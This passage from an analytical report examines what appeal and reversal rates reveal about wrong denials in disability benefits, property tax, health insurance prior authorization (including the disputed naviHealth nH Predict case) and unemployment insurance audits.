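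Yet the total share of denials reversed hardly changed. If the people who used to stop after reconsideration had won as often as those who continued, removing the stage should have raised the share in the last column by 1.2 to 1.6 points in 2000, but it fell by 0.3 points. The fall between 2017 and 2020 is smaller than it looks, because about 8,400 of the 2020 cases were still waiting for a decision. So the people the extra stage deterred seem to have had weaker cases, on average, than those who persisted.

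The evidence is far from conclusive. The total can move by a point for other reasons, as it did between the 1996 and 1997 claims, and the pandemic disrupted the later comparison. The SSA also changed how it assigned grants to appeal levels from 2000. Comparing the ten states directly with the other forty would be a much better test. For now, the figures are a reason not to assume that everybody who gives up would have won, in Britain or in America.

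They also leave out the people who never appeal, a much larger group. An extra stage also makes those who persist wait longer. The median PIP reconsideration on a new claim took 43 days in April 2026, down from 79 days three months earlier.

### Deadlines and evidence

Deadlines can cause wrong refusals as well as block appeals against them. In 2021 the DWP changed how long claimants had to return the main PIP form, and automatically refused those who missed the date. Requests for reconsideration rose, and in July the share that led to a changed award jumped. DWP attributes the jump mainly to these refusals. Many people who had missed the deadline evidently got their claims reopened when they asked, but those who never asked were left with a refusal that wasn't based on their disability.

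Evidence matters even after a person has asked for a review. In 2019 DWP staff began contacting claimants, where appropriate, to collect more evidence during the reconsideration. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. This before-and-after comparison doesn't establish that the contact caused the increase, and the rate later fell back to its 2018 level. It was 26% by early 2026. The DWP could measure how much the contact helps by contacting a random half of claimants.

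*Beyond Explanation* puts evidence at the centre of its account of why challenges fail. Its author, Matthew Stewart, distinguishes five failures:

- *Opacity*: the person does not know the reason for the decision.
- *Explanation without evidence*: the person knows the reason but can't check it. An applicant refused for "insufficient credit history" may be unable to see whether the lender used the right records.
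- *Evidence without a forum*: the person can show that something went wrong but has nowhere to take it.
- *A forum without standards*: reviewers can decide however they like.
- *Standards without remedies*: the challenge succeeds and nothing changes.

The first two correspond to steps in the funnel, and the last two arise once a review has begun. The list leaves out people who never see the notice, do not know their rights or miss the deadline, so it is more useful for understanding disputes that people have already started than for understanding why others never start one.

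Stewart then examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. Among the resolved cases, 101 of 109 succeeded when the people affected had at least partial access to evidence about how the system had treated them, compared with 1 of 11 when they had none. Explanations made little difference by comparison, since all four cases with a detailed explanation but no evidence failed. The one success without evidence came after California locked many people out of unemployment benefits and reversed course under public and political pressure.

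These percentages do not show what would happen if everybody got access. Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects selection, since lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove and a strong case may win both access and the final judgment. His rule for borderline cases also made access partly a measure of how good the case was, because he coded a case as having partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims and as having none if their claims stayed general. He coded every case himself, and checked his consistency only by recoding 50 of them two weeks later. The paper's counts of failures with access differ from one passage to another.

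The effect of legal help is also hard to separate from the effect of access to evidence. Government agencies and well-funded public-interest groups got evidence in all 85 of their resolved cases, so there are no cases without it to compare. Excluding suits against online platforms, clients of private lawyers won all 17 cases with access and 1 of 8 without it. The lawyers may have obtained the evidence, or they may have taken the cases because the evidence was already available.

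Stewart proposes letting people test the system that refused them by submitting up to 50 altered versions of their own application to see whether the result changes. In his example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60, then changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and scores 0.71. The employer would have to justify the difference. Testing would give people the evidence that an explanation doesn't, but only if they already know they can ask for a test.

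### Who drops out

Children refused SSI are half as likely as adults to reach a reconsideration, and half as likely to go on to a hearing if they lose the reconsideration. An adult normally has to pursue the claim for them. Their cases seem to have some chance of success, since they win more often than adults at reconsideration, though less often at hearings. The comparison is rough because the legal test of disability is different for children.

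Among adults, appeal rates differ with work history. People who claimed both SSI and disability insurance took 52% of their denials to reconsideration, compared with 44% for people who claimed SSI alone. Eventually, 24% of the first group's denials and 17% of the second group's were reversed. Claimants with little recent work may have less money, weaker medical records or less help, but SSA's tables can't separate these causes.

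Property tax appeals show a similar pattern. *Fairness Drift* found that appeals and reductions rise with a home's value, and it cites research by Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2025), which found that lower-income and Hispanic owners appeal least. Owners of cheaper homes in Cook County, Illinois, had particular reason to appeal, because the assessor had long valued their homes too high relative to expensive ones.

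In 2021 the county brought in a machine-learning model to value homes in Chicago, with some hand review afterwards. The study measures unfairness as the slope of the ratio of assessed value to sale price against sale price, with both on log scales. A slope of zero means that cheap and expensive homes are assessed at the same proportion of their price. In 2020 Chicago's slope was about −0.43, meaning that cheaper homes were assessed at a higher proportion. The reform raised the slope by 0.216, removing about half of the bias against cheaper homes. The assessment of a $200,000 home fell by about 19%, or $39,000, relative to that of a $543,000 home. If the whole adjustment came from lowering the cheaper home's assessment, its owner would save around $660 a year in tax. The study had only three areas to compare, so the estimate is less precise than it looks.

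Appeals to the assessor did not undo this gain. The estimated effect is nearly identical when the study uses the values that the assessor set after hearing appeals. These appeals may still have favoured expensive homes, because the study measures a change, and any effect that was the same before and after the reform would cancel out. The study also leaves out the Board of Review, which hears the second round of appeals and sets the value used for the tax bill.

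The reform reached owners who would never have appealed, which is an advantage of fixing the first decision. It did not work in the southern suburbs, where prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods had nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, then stalled just as the new model took effect in 2023. The model set values too high where prices had been rising fastest, so the new errors mostly affected the kind of owners who seldom appeal.

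### Do people stay silent because the decision was right?

An agency can reply that most people who don't appeal agree with the decision. People know their own circumstances, and those with poor cases have little reason to spend months on an appeal. Some recover or find work, and others file a new claim, which counts as dropping out in the statistics. The SSI comparison above offers some support for this argument, at least for people who stop after losing once.

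Success rates among people who appeal can't show whether a group appeals less because its cases are weaker or because it faces more obstacles to appealing. If people in two groups appeal whenever they think they have at least a 30% chance of winning, the group with more weak cases will appeal less often, but its appeals may succeed about as often as the other group's. The same pattern would appear if both groups had equally good cases but half of one group never understood the letter. Among adults who appealed at reconsideration, 14.0% of those claiming only SSI and 14.5% of those claiming both benefits won, which is consistent with either explanation.

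A stronger test is to review the decisions that nobody contested. The Michigan review described earlier did this, and it reversed most of the fraud findings that the computer had made alone. The lack of a challenge there did not mean that the accusation was right, although Michigan's notices and software were unusually bad.

For other systems, the agency can ignore uncontested cases only if they are so much weaker than contested ones that almost none deserve reversal, and only a random audit can establish that. Adults with SSI claims from 2021 did not seek reconsideration of about 314,000 initial denials. Among denials that were reconsidered, 43% were eventually reversed. If the uncontested denials were only a quarter as likely to deserve reversal, about 34,000 people would still have gone without a benefit they could have won.

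### Cheaper challenges and AI-written appeals

A language model can turn a refusal letter and a few notes into a competent appeal within minutes. Several services already do this for people whose health insurer has refused to pay. The effect on appeals depends on which people had not appealed because of the effort of writing.

Suppose a benefit is worth $400 and an appeal costs the claimant $250 in time. With a 50% chance of winning, the expected gain is $200, so the appeal is not worth bringing. If AI cuts the cost to $50, that appeal becomes worthwhile, but so does one with a 15% chance of winning, where the expected gain is $60. Lower costs therefore attract both strong and weak cases, and how the reversal rate changes depends on the mix.

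The table shows three ways in which cheap drafting could change System B from the earlier example, where 10,000 decisions were wrong.

| | System B today | Mostly good cases join | Many poor cases join | Many poor cases join and reviewers rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions reviewed | 6,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Right decisions reviewed | 1,200 | 1,300 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions reversed | 5,400 | 7,200 | 7,200 | 4,800 |
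| Right decisions reversed | 360 | 390 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Reversal rate | 80% | 82% | 57% | 43% |
| Correction share | 54% | 72% | 72% | 48% |

In the third column, the reversal rate drops sharply even though the channel corrects a third more errors. An organisation that looked only at the rate might blame frivolous appeals and make the form harder again. In the last column, the extra work overwhelms the reviewers, who now reverse 60% of the wrong decisions they see instead of 90%, so the channel corrects fewer errors than before even though more people appeal. To correct more errors than before, reviewers would have to reverse more than 67.5% of the 8,000 wrong decisions under review.

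Drafting is also only one step in challenging a decision. A chatbot can explain a letter and point out a deadline, but it can't help someone who never opened the letter or supply a missing medical report. If most appeals fail for lack of evidence, better drafting will mainly lead to more well-written appeals that still fail.

The official figures show no clear surge in challenges so far. Requests for PIP reconsideration were 10% higher in the quarter to April 2026 than a year earlier, but new claims grew by 15%, and requests were still below their 2019 peak. For adult SSI, the share of denials that reached reconsideration was 47% for 2020 claims, 48% for 2021 and 49% for 2022. Neither set of statistics records whether a claimant used AI, so even a sharp rise would be hard to interpret.

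A benefits agency could measure the effect directly by offering a drafting tool to a random half of the people it refuses. It would then re-examine a random sample of refusals from both halves, including uncontested ones, and compare how many of the wrong refusals had been corrected.

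## What reversal rates show: evidence from health insurance

American health insurers reverse a large share of the refusals that patients and doctors contest. Critics can take this as proof that insurers refuse too much, and insurers can reply that the doctor sent the decisive record late. The published rates fit both explanations because they count all reversals together, whatever the reason.

### Reasons for a reversal

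A reviewer might approve treatment that an insurer first refused for any of five reasons.

| Reason | Example | Was the refusal wrong on the file as it stood? | Did the patient have the wrong outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original error | The insurer overlooked a note that the patient could not stand unaided | Yes | Yes |
| New evidence | The hospital sends that note only with the appeal | No | Yes |
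| Different standard | The insurer applied its own guideline and the reviewer applies Medicare's | Only by the reviewer's standard | Only by the reviewer's standard |
| Goodwill | The insurer still thinks it was right but finds it cheaper to pay | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reviewer's mistake | The reviewer misreads a scan | No | No |

In private Medicare Advantage plans, differences in standards should matter less than they used to, because since the 2024 plan year insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria wherever full criteria exist. But federal rules do not require insurers to report why they reversed a refusal, so outsiders have to infer how common each reason is.

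### How the selection of disputes shapes the rate

The standard argument about selection comes from lawsuits. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why the share of trials that plaintiffs win may reveal little about the disputes that never reach trial. A trial costs both sides more than a settlement, so they settle unless the plaintiff is much more optimistic than the defendant. They go to trial only if

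(P − D) × J > C − S

where P and D are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, J is the sum at stake, and C and S are the two sides' combined costs of a trial and of a settlement. If $50,000 is at stake and a trial costs $20,000 more than settling, the estimates have to differ by more than 40 percentage points.

The two sides rarely disagree enough about a clear case to take it to trial, but when a case is close, a small difference in how they read the facts can lead each side to expect to win. Trials therefore come mostly from close disputes, and plaintiffs win about half of them whether or not the law favours plaintiffs.

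The result depends on both sides having similar information and similar amounts to lose. A defendant who would lose more than the award, for instance through bad publicity, settles more of the cases it might lose, so plaintiffs win fewer than half of the cases that go to trial.

The model does not fit a first appeal against a health insurer well. The insurer itself decides the appeal, so there is no bargaining beforehand, and the only selection comes from patients or doctors choosing whether to appeal. There is therefore no reason for the success rate to move towards 50%. A reversal at this stage is more like a settlement than a verdict. The model fits independent review better, because those disputes remain after the insurer has refused to give way.

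### Medicare Advantage in 2024

The fullest figures are in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis of what insurers report to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Insurers refused 4.1 million requests wholly or partly, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and the insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed ones, again wholly or partly. Out of every 1,000 denials:

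- 885 went unappealed;
- 93 were overturned on appeal;
- 22 survived an appeal.

So appeals undid about 9% of denials, and roughly 3.7 million stayed in force. If the insurer's own ruling on appeal is the reference standard, at least 93 of the 1,000 denials were wrong. The share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9% to 98%, because the 885 uncontested denials could all have been right or all have been wrong. Narrowing that range requires looking at the denials themselves, as the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services has done with a sample of case files.

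The appeal rate varies much more between insurers than the reversal rate does. Kaiser members or their doctors appealed only 1.6% of denials and won 51% of those appeals, so appeals undid less than 1% of Kaiser's denials. At CVS, they appealed 19.9% of denials. Even at Kaiser's reversal rate, which was the lowest of all the insurers, appeals would have undone about 10% of CVS's denials. Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals and requires few approvals, but comparing only reversal rates would miss most of the difference between the two companies.

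### The break in the series in 2025

A year later the reversal rate appeared to have fallen sharply. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives rates of 67% for Medicare Advantage in 2025, 47% for Medicaid managed care (private plans that cover people on low incomes) and 43% for the Affordable Care Act (ACA) Marketplace, where people buy their own insurance. The Marketplace figure covers only states that use the federal site, HealthCare.gov.

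The drop from 80.7% to 67% is not evidence that insurers became less willing to reverse, because the two figures measure different things.

| | 2024 figure | 2025 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Standard and urgent | Standard only |
| Insurers | All that reported to CMS | The six largest, with 69% of members |
| Averaging | All appeals pooled | Weighted by each plan's membership |
| Appeals counted | The insurer's own reconsideration | All levels, under guidance that CMS seems to have added in early 2026 |

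Weighting alone can change the average reversal rate substantially. Suppose two insurers have equal membership. One decides 900 appeals and reverses 90% of them, and the other decides 100 and reverses 40%. Pooling the appeals gives a rate of 85%, but weighting by membership gives 65%. Kaiser resembles the second insurer. It reversed 40% of appealed denials in 2025, and its members file few appeals but count fully in the new average.

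The denial rate supports this explanation. It apparently rose from 7.7% to 12% in the same year, as one would expect from a method that gives more weight to UnitedHealth. UnitedHealth is the largest insurer in the market, handles few requests per member and denies an unusually high share of them.

The gap between the three markets in 2025 is more informative. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid and Marketplace plans have no such automatic review. KFF reports that the Inspector General has suggested the automatic review encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to look closely at their own denials on the first appeal. Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 54% in the Marketplace and no more than 48% in Medicaid. That pattern fits the suggestion, although the markets also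 differ in their patients and services. UnitedHealth is a counterexample, since it reversed 81% in Medicaid without automatic review.

### Skilled nursing, rehabilitation and long-term hospitals

Averages across all services hide large differences. The Inspector General's office (HHS OIG) collected data for June 2024 on patients leaving hospital who needed further care in a facility. According to PALTmed (2026), a professional association for this kind of care, the 19 companies in the data covered about 86% of Medicare Advantage members. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compares the results for the three types of facility. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

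| | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | All denials undone | Requests still refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 10% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 47% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 57% |

Appeals undid a fairly similar share of all denials in the three groups, and patients who asked for inpatient rehabilitation were almost five times as likely to end up with a refusal as those who asked for skilled nursing. Ranking the groups by reversal rate nevertheless makes the skilled nursing decisions look by far the worst. Cost may partly explain the difference in refusals. In 2023 traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a skilled nursing stay, $24,000 for a rehabilitation stay and $43,000 for a long-term hospital stay.

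Denial and reversal rates differ greatly between insurers, even for the same type of care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that insurers refused between 0.4% and 23% of skilled nursing requests. They refused 40% of requests for people already living in a nursing home, compared with 11% of other requests. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that the reversal rate for rehabilitation ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. MedCity News (2026) reports that CVS, Humana and UnitedHealth refused 71% to 80% of long-term hospital requests, while the other companies together refused 42%.

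HHS OIG concluded from the 95% reversal rate that insurers had initially denied some patients medically necessary care, and it was concerned about the denials that nobody appealed. KFF offers another possible explanation, which is that an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to reverse a denial rather than let it go to the independent reviewer, because losing there lowers the plan's star rating, Medicare's public quality score. Becker's, in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, reports that UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed skilled nursing denials. That rate could mean that almost none of those denials was justified, or that the company reversed them regardless of merit.

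Patients lose time in either case. LeadingAge, which represents non-profit providers of care for older people, says that skilled nursing appeals took six days on average and that 17% took ten days or more, while patients waited in hospital.

### naviHealth and its algorithm

UnitedHealth owns a contractor, naviHealth, that also decides requests for other insurers. HHS OIG found that naviHealth handled half of all skilled nursing requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers that decided requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

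naviHealth differed from the rest of the industry mainly in how often it denied care. These shares imply that it issued nearly three-fifths of all skilled nursing denials. For the overall reversal rate to be 95% when naviHealth's was 97%, the rate for all other denials must have been around 92%, assuming that patients appealed both groups about equally often. Very high reversal rates were therefore normal across the industry.

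The role of nH Predict, naviHealth's algorithm, in these refusals is disputed. Plaintiffs in a Minnesota class action allege that UnitedHealth used it in place of doctors to deny care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which relies on sworn statements, describes a tool that compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how long the stay in a skilled nursing facility will last and what help the person will need afterwards. By the company's account, care coordinators, who are nurses or therapists, use the tool to plan discharges and to help choose when to review whether a stay should continue. The company says that coordinators can approve care but only physicians refuse it, and that physicians do so without relying on the tool.

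Two claims by UnitedHealth limit what the June 2024 data can show about the algorithm. It says that its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization in May 2023, a year before the data begin, and that naviHealth does not use the tool for rehabilitation facilities or long-term hospitals. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), the magistrate judge accepted the second claim because the plaintiffs had offered nothing to contradict it. Yet naviHealth's denial rates for those two types of facility were 73% and 68%, compared with 14% for skilled nursing. If UnitedHealth's account is right, the algorithm did not produce any of these rates.

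The lawsuit mostly concerns a later decision, whether to keep paying for a stay that has already begun, and the evidence against the company is more suggestive there. The court cited *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, for its finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth adopted the contractor and the software together, the increase can't be attributed to either. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, also cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Potter is a critic of the industry, but if he describes the documents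 accurately, a physician's signature on each refusal would not show how much the algorithm influenced it.

Potter also explains that the "90% error rate" often quoted in posts about nH Predict comes from the complaint and is the reversal rate among the roughly 0.2% of patients who appealed. At those rates, appeals reversed about two in every thousand denials. The 90% figure does not measure how often the algorithm was wrong, and would not even if the company had let the algorithm decide every case.

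No court has ruled on whether nH Predict decided coverage. The judge deferred that question and allowed claims for breach of contract to proceed to discovery, when each side must hand over documents. UnitedHealth must produce records of how it used and oversaw the tool and of the performance measures it applied to coordinators, but not the tool's data, rules or source code. As of August 2026, the plaintiffs' experts had not yet reported and the court had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026).

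### Independent review in New York and elsewhere

Patients in New York who lose an appeal to their insurer can take it to outside medical experts. These experts overturned 38% of the denials they reviewed in 2019 and almost 53% in 2025, according to a study by researchers at Brown University, the University of Texas at San Antonio and the University of Chicago, reported by the trade news site Healthcare Dive. Over the whole period, the experts decided 51,394 cases and overturned the denial in 46.7% of them, according to MHANYS, a mental health association in the state.

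A study of 51,236 independent reviews in California, New York, Oregon and Washington between 2019 and 2023 found a similar overall reversal rate of 46%, according to Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review*. The two studies overlap heavily, since 33,259 of these cases came from New York.

Both results are close to the 50% that Priest and Klein's argument would suggest, but this may only be because they average very different rates. New York's reviewers overturned 78.4% of refusals of home health care, and the rates for individual insurers ran from about 36% to 85%. UCSF's *Insurance Appeals* found that reviewers in the same four states overturned nearly a third of refusals of genetic tests for cancer. *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals for Denied GLP‐1* found that appeals over GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity,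 seldom succeed once they reach Medicare's independent reviewers. By 2025, about half of the unsuccessful appeals were for uses that regulators had not approved. The rates would not vary this much if selection were pushing every kind of dispute towards an even split.

The rise in New York is also hard to interpret. Home care accounted for one case in eight, and without it the overall rate would have been about 42%. More home care cases would therefore raise the overall rate, but they cannot explain the whole rise, because the 2019 rate was already below 42%. Insurers may also have made worse decisions or conceded fewer good appeals before they reached the experts, or the experts may have become more generous. The number of external appeals grew as well, and if the additional ones had been mostly weak, the success rate should have fallen. The researchers suspect that oversight of the insurers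 is not working as intended, though their study did not examine the causes.

### Refused claims after treatment

All the Medicare Advantage figures above concern approval before treatment. Appeals are even rarer when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment that has already taken place. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports about 85 million denied claims from in-network doctors and hospitals. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of them, or 0.3%, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered, so appeals overturned about one denial in a thousand.

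That figure is a poor guide to how many people needed an appeal. Only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for denials concerned medical necessity, while 25% were administrative, such as a duplicate or late claim, and 36% were "other". A billing office can correct a misspelled name, resubmit the claim and get it paid without appealing. The data leave out claims paid on resubmission, but if the office files a new claim instead, the original still counts as a denial.

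*Variation in medical claim denials*, a study of a large claims database, shows how much correction can happen outside formal appeals. Its figures for inpatient care are as follows.

| | Initially denied | Denials later overturned | Finally denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 20.0% | 58.5% | 8.3% |
| Medicaid | 14.4% | 65.1% | 5.0% |
| Commercial insurance | 14.9% | 72.8% | 4.1% |

The final column equals the first multiplied by the share not overturned, so the middle column must cover all initial denials, not only those formally appealed. Insurers eventually paid more than half of the claims they had initially denied. So many of these denials probably get a second look because hospitals have staff to pursue unpaid bills, while patients waiting for approval usually have no such help.

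The same table shows why a high reversal rate can accompany a good result. Commercial insurers overturned the largest share of their inpatient denials and ended with the fewest. For doctors' services, Medicare Advantage overturned 60.8% of denials and commercial insurers 46.4%, yet both ended up refusing about 4% of claims, because Medicare Advantage had refused a larger share of claims at first and later paid more of them.

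### Three readings of a high reversal rate

A high reversal rate may mean that the first decisions were bad. It may also mean that patients and doctors appeal only their strongest cases, or that the first request lacked a document that was included with the appeal. KFF raises this last possibility in several of its analyses.

The figures for care after a hospital stay give some support to the idea that people with stronger cases are more likely to appeal, because the service with the fewest appeals per denial had the highest success rate. Medicare Advantage figures over a longer period suggest otherwise. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, yet insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials in every year. If the earlier appeals had been the strongest cases, the additional ones should have been weaker and the share overturned should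 have dropped noticeably. This evidence is only suggestive, because the mix of denials may have changed over the period.

Missing paperwork is a poor explanation for the skilled nursing figures. The same hospitals often request all three types of facility, so careless documentation should lead to many reversals for each type. But insurers reversed 95% of appealed refusals for skilled nursing and fewer than half for the other two. It is also unclear why paperwork would lead one insurer to refuse 0.4% of requests and another 23%, unless they require very different documents. A better explanation for skilled nursing is that insurers issued many refusals they could not defend or did not think worth defending. The evidence for Medicare Advantage as a whole does not show whether reversals came from bad decisions or late documents.

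The readings also have different implications for people who never appealed. If appellants choose their cases well, most uncontested refusals were probably right. If the problem is missing documents, many uncontested refusals probably have the same gap, and those patients were entitled to care that a complete file would have secured. An insurer that attributes its reversals to missing paperwork therefore implies that its other refusals may include many wrong outcomes.

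An insurer could test this cheaply by giving independent doctors the original files from a random sample of reversed refusals, without telling them the outcomes or showing them anything added later. If the doctors approved 150 of 200, the first decisions were wrong in about three-quarters of the reversals. If they approved only 20, most of the reversals depended on later information, and the insurer should find out why its reviewers had not asked for it.

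### What insurers must publish

A federal regulation from 2024 required insurers to publish statistics on prior authorization for the first time in several markets. It covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the related children's programme and the HealthCare.gov plans. By 31 March each year, insurers must put the following on their websites for the previous year:

- the percentage of requests they approved and denied, separately for standard and urgent requests;
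- the percentage of standard requests they approved after an appeal;
- the percentage they approved after extending the time for review;
- the average and median time they took to decide.

The most serious omission is the number of appeals. Without it, readers can't tell an insurer like System A in the earlier example from one like System B, which had the same reversal rate but corrected six times as many errors. KFF points out that an insurer reporting a 0% reversal rate doesn't have to disclose whether it rejected every appeal or received none.

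Insurers also do not have to break the figures down by service, so a company could publish a single unremarkable average that combines a 95% reversal rate for skilled nursing with a 36% rate for long-term hospitals. They need not give reasons for reversals, report appeals of urgent requests or identify contractors such as naviHealth. The regulation excludes drugs and the self-funded employer plans that cover most workers with job-based insurance. CMS offers a template, but most insurers used their own formats.

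A rule that CMS proposed in 2026 would fix part of this. Insurers would have to publish counts as well as percentages, including how many requests they approved and how many they still refused after an appeal. Readers could add those two counts to get the number of appeals, then divide by the number of denials to get the challenge rate. The proposal would also extend the reporting to drugs and standardise the denominators, but it would not require separate figures for each service.

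For Medicare Advantage, CMS is running a voluntary pilot that collects data by service, and it plans to make such reporting compulsory from 2027. KFF expects the results to take several years to appear. HHS OIG recommended that CMS go further and regularly collect a record of each request, including the type of service and the contractor that decided it. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, which HHS OIG still lists as unimplemented. A bill before Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. None of the existing figures show this.

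## Random audits of decisions that nobody challenged

Even if insurers published the number of appeals, readers would not know how many uncontested refusals were wrong. Complaints and reviews of suspicious-looking cases can't provide that figure, because people choose those cases for reasons related to error. A random audit samples from all decisions, so it includes uncontested ones in proportion to their number, and its results can represent the whole caseload.

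### The Denied Claims Accuracy programme

The US Department of Labor has states run an audit of this kind, called Denied Claims Accuracy, for unemployment insurance. From 1987 the department sampled only payments, mainly to find overpayments, so nobody knew how often states refused people who qualified. It tried out an audit of refusals in five states in 1997–98, and participation is now mandatory. The programme treats three kinds of denial separately:

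- *Monetary*: the worker earned too little, or worked too few hours, in the period that counts towards eligibility.
- *Separation*: the worker quit without good cause, or the employer dismissed him or her for misconduct.
- *Nonseparation*: the worker was not able to work, available for work or looking for it, or broke another continuing rule, such as reporting to the agency on time.

Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025), each state normally draws three denials of each kind every week, to reach at least 150 of each kind in a year. State investigators then reopen each case. They read the file, conduct new interviews and collect new evidence, as O'Rourke (2025) explains in *Workers Denied*, a guide to the data written for the National Employment Law Project.

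Investigators examine only the reason the state gave for denying the claim. The state may have been wrong that a worker quit without good cause, but she may still have been ineligible for another reason. About a quarter of Massachusetts's errors in separation denials in 2023 were of this type, so an "improper" denial does not always mean that the state owed the worker money.

The published tables sort denials by legal ground, not by whether software or an official decided. They are evidence about mass adjudication in general.

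### From two error rates to a correction share

The Department of Labor publishes two error rates for each kind of denial. The improper denial rate is the share of denials that investigators found to be wrong. The adjusted rate leaves out wrong denials that the agency had already corrected, or that the claimant had overturned on appeal, before the investigators finished. Both rates are shares of all denials, so:

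Share corrected by the end of the audit = (improper rate − adjusted rate) ÷ improper rate

*The Incidence and Cost of Wrongfully Denied Unemployment Benefits* (Woodbury and Vroman, 2001) gives both rates from the pilot for Nebraska, New Jersey, South Carolina, West Virginia and Wisconsin combined. The last two rows of the table show the formula applied to these figures.

| | Monetary | Separation | Nonseparation |
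|---|---|---|---|
| Denials audited | 901 | 1,006 | 1,004 |
| Improper rate | 16.0% | 8.7% | 15.0% |
| Adjusted rate | 11.2% | 6.4% | 12.9% |
| Share corrected | 30% | 26% | 14% |
| Share corrected by the agency's own checks alone | 30% | 8% | 8% |

For every kind of denial, at least 70% of the wrong ones were still in force when the auditors finished. Agencies and appeals corrected different errors. Agencies fixed many wrong monetary denials themselves. Many of these resulted from employers misreporting wages, which an agency can correct once it has the right figures. Appeals corrected no monetary denials but accounted for most of the corrections of separation denials, which usually involved a mistaken judgment by the agency.

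### Who appealed in the pilot

Because investigators judged every sampled denial, the pilot also offers a direct test of whether people with wrong decisions are more likely to appeal.

| | Monetary | Separation | Nonseparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials that claimants appealed | None | About 28% | Under 9% |
| Right denials that claimants appealed | 1% | 16% | 7% |

(The second row is calculated from Woodbury and Vroman's counts.)

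Claimants who were wrongly denied on separation grounds were less than twice as likely to appeal as those who were rightly denied on those grounds, and for nonseparation denials there was hardly any difference. Shavell's case for appeals depends on losing parties knowing which decisions are mistaken, but these claimants either did not know or did not act on what they knew. An agency could not have inferred that its denials were right because claimants did not appeal them.

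The separation appeals also give rare estimates of how often reviewers reverse right and wrong decisions. Claimants brought 174 appeals, of which 64 were still pending when the pilot's data went to Washington. Of the other 110, 39 (35%) had ended in a reversal. Appeal bodies had reversed 15 of the 20 denials that the auditors judged wrong (75%) and 24 of the 90 they judged right (27%). By the auditors' standard, more than 60% of the reversals were mistaken.

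The auditors may have been wrong about some of those 24, since a hearing can bring out facts that an interview misses. The numbers are also small. But an appeals office could not have known from its 35% reversal rate alone that it was reversing so many apparently sound denials, or that nearly three-quarters of the unsound ones had never reached it.

### Appeals that outlast the audit

The adjusted rate counts only corrections made before investigators close a case, and states are supposed to complete 85% of denial cases within 90 days, so later appeals can raise the share corrected. In the pilot, they could have raised it from 26% to about 30% at most, because only 3 of the 64 pending separation appeals concerned wrong denials.

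Social Security disability cases take far longer to reach a hearing, so a 90-day audit would miss most of the eventual corrections. An evaluator can avoid this by recording the auditors' verdicts first, then checking the same cases again once nearly all appeals are over. Corrections that the audit itself prompts, such as a payment the agency makes after learning of the error, should not count, because the person would not have received them through the ordinary channels.

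### The 2023 national figures

O'Rourke reports the following national results for 2023. The last three rows are shares of the improper denials.

| | Monetary | Separation | Nonseparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials audited | 7,469 | 7,719 | 7,726 |
| Improper | 11.26% | 11.05% | 12.94% |
| Agency had already resolved the error | 13.10% | 2.20% | 10.45% |
| Agency spotted the issue but took the wrong action | 10.81% | 49.87% | 32.64% |
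| Normal procedures could not have detected the error | 44.67% | 20.74% | 37.57% |

The resolved shares count what agencies fixed themselves. The programme records appeals separately, so the full share corrected, calculated from the adjusted rates, could be higher. If the pilot is a guide, the difference would be largest for separation denials. (The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management* page now lists tables for 2024 as well.)

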